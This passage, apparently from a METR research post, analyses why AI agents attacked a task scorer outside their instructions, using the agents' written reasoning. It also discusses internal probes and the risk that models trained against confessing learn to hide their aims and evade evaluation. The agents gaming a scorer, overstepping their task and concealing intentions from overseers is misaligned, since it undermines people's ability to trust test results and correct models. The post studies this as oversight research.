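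Without the written reasoning, an observer could easily have reached a different conclusion about what the agents wanted. The agents had already worked out the answers they needed to submit, and the investigators understand that these would have passed. Yet the agents still searched for information about the scorer, so an observer who assumed that they knew how the test worked would have to suppose that they wanted more than a passing score. Their reasoning shows that they wrongly believed the scorer would read their records and reject an answer obtained in a forbidden way. Given that belief, the search fits the aim of passing quite well. The written reasoning was direct evidence of the belief, which was not available for Dennett's mouse.

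The agents' reasoning is also evidence that they had not misunderstood their instructions. Many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and the investigators found no agent that concluded it was intended to be part of the task.

The goal of getting a passing score doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior. Some risked failing their own task to collect information for others, and described this as altruistic. They may have had the wider goal of helping the group succeed, or they may have cooperated out of habit, since one researcher noted that their training had taught them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. METR did not investigate this. Many agents also had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting, which makes it less natural to look for a single objective behind it.

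These figures are uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the labels and the investigators had no time to check them in detail. The model was also involved in the attack, and the investigators found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. The ranking of the top two motives is especially uncertain. At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both labels, so choosing the main motive was a matter of judgment, and some agents may have wanted the records of other attempts in order to learn about the scorer.

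### What internal evidence adds

A model's written reasoning is still behavior, and training can change it like any other output. It is useful because it often contains what the actions leave out, such as a false belief about a scorer. Probes get closer to the mechanism but give less clear results, and a critic's estimate or a decoded map may be only weakly related to what the system does next.

Internal evidence seems most useful for suggesting objectives to test. In an example from Anthropic, internal inspection suggested to the investigator that a model recommended bottled water too often, and the investigator then confirmed this by talking to the model. An auditor who relied on conversation alone might never have thought to ask about water. But if the CoinRun researchers had looked only at the critic and never built the permeable wall, they would have settled on the wrong goal.

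This works less well if training teaches a model to hide its aims. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that helped the investigator with their easier models often made it less successful with models trained more strongly against confessing. In June, METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, partly because OpenAI had refrained from training the model on its written reasoning, which could have taught it to conceal its intentions. METR may worry more if later models misbehave much less, because such a model might have better aims or might have learned to evade detection, and its behavior in tests could look the same either way. METR thinks outsiders can't rule out evasion with an ordinary evaluation before release, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.
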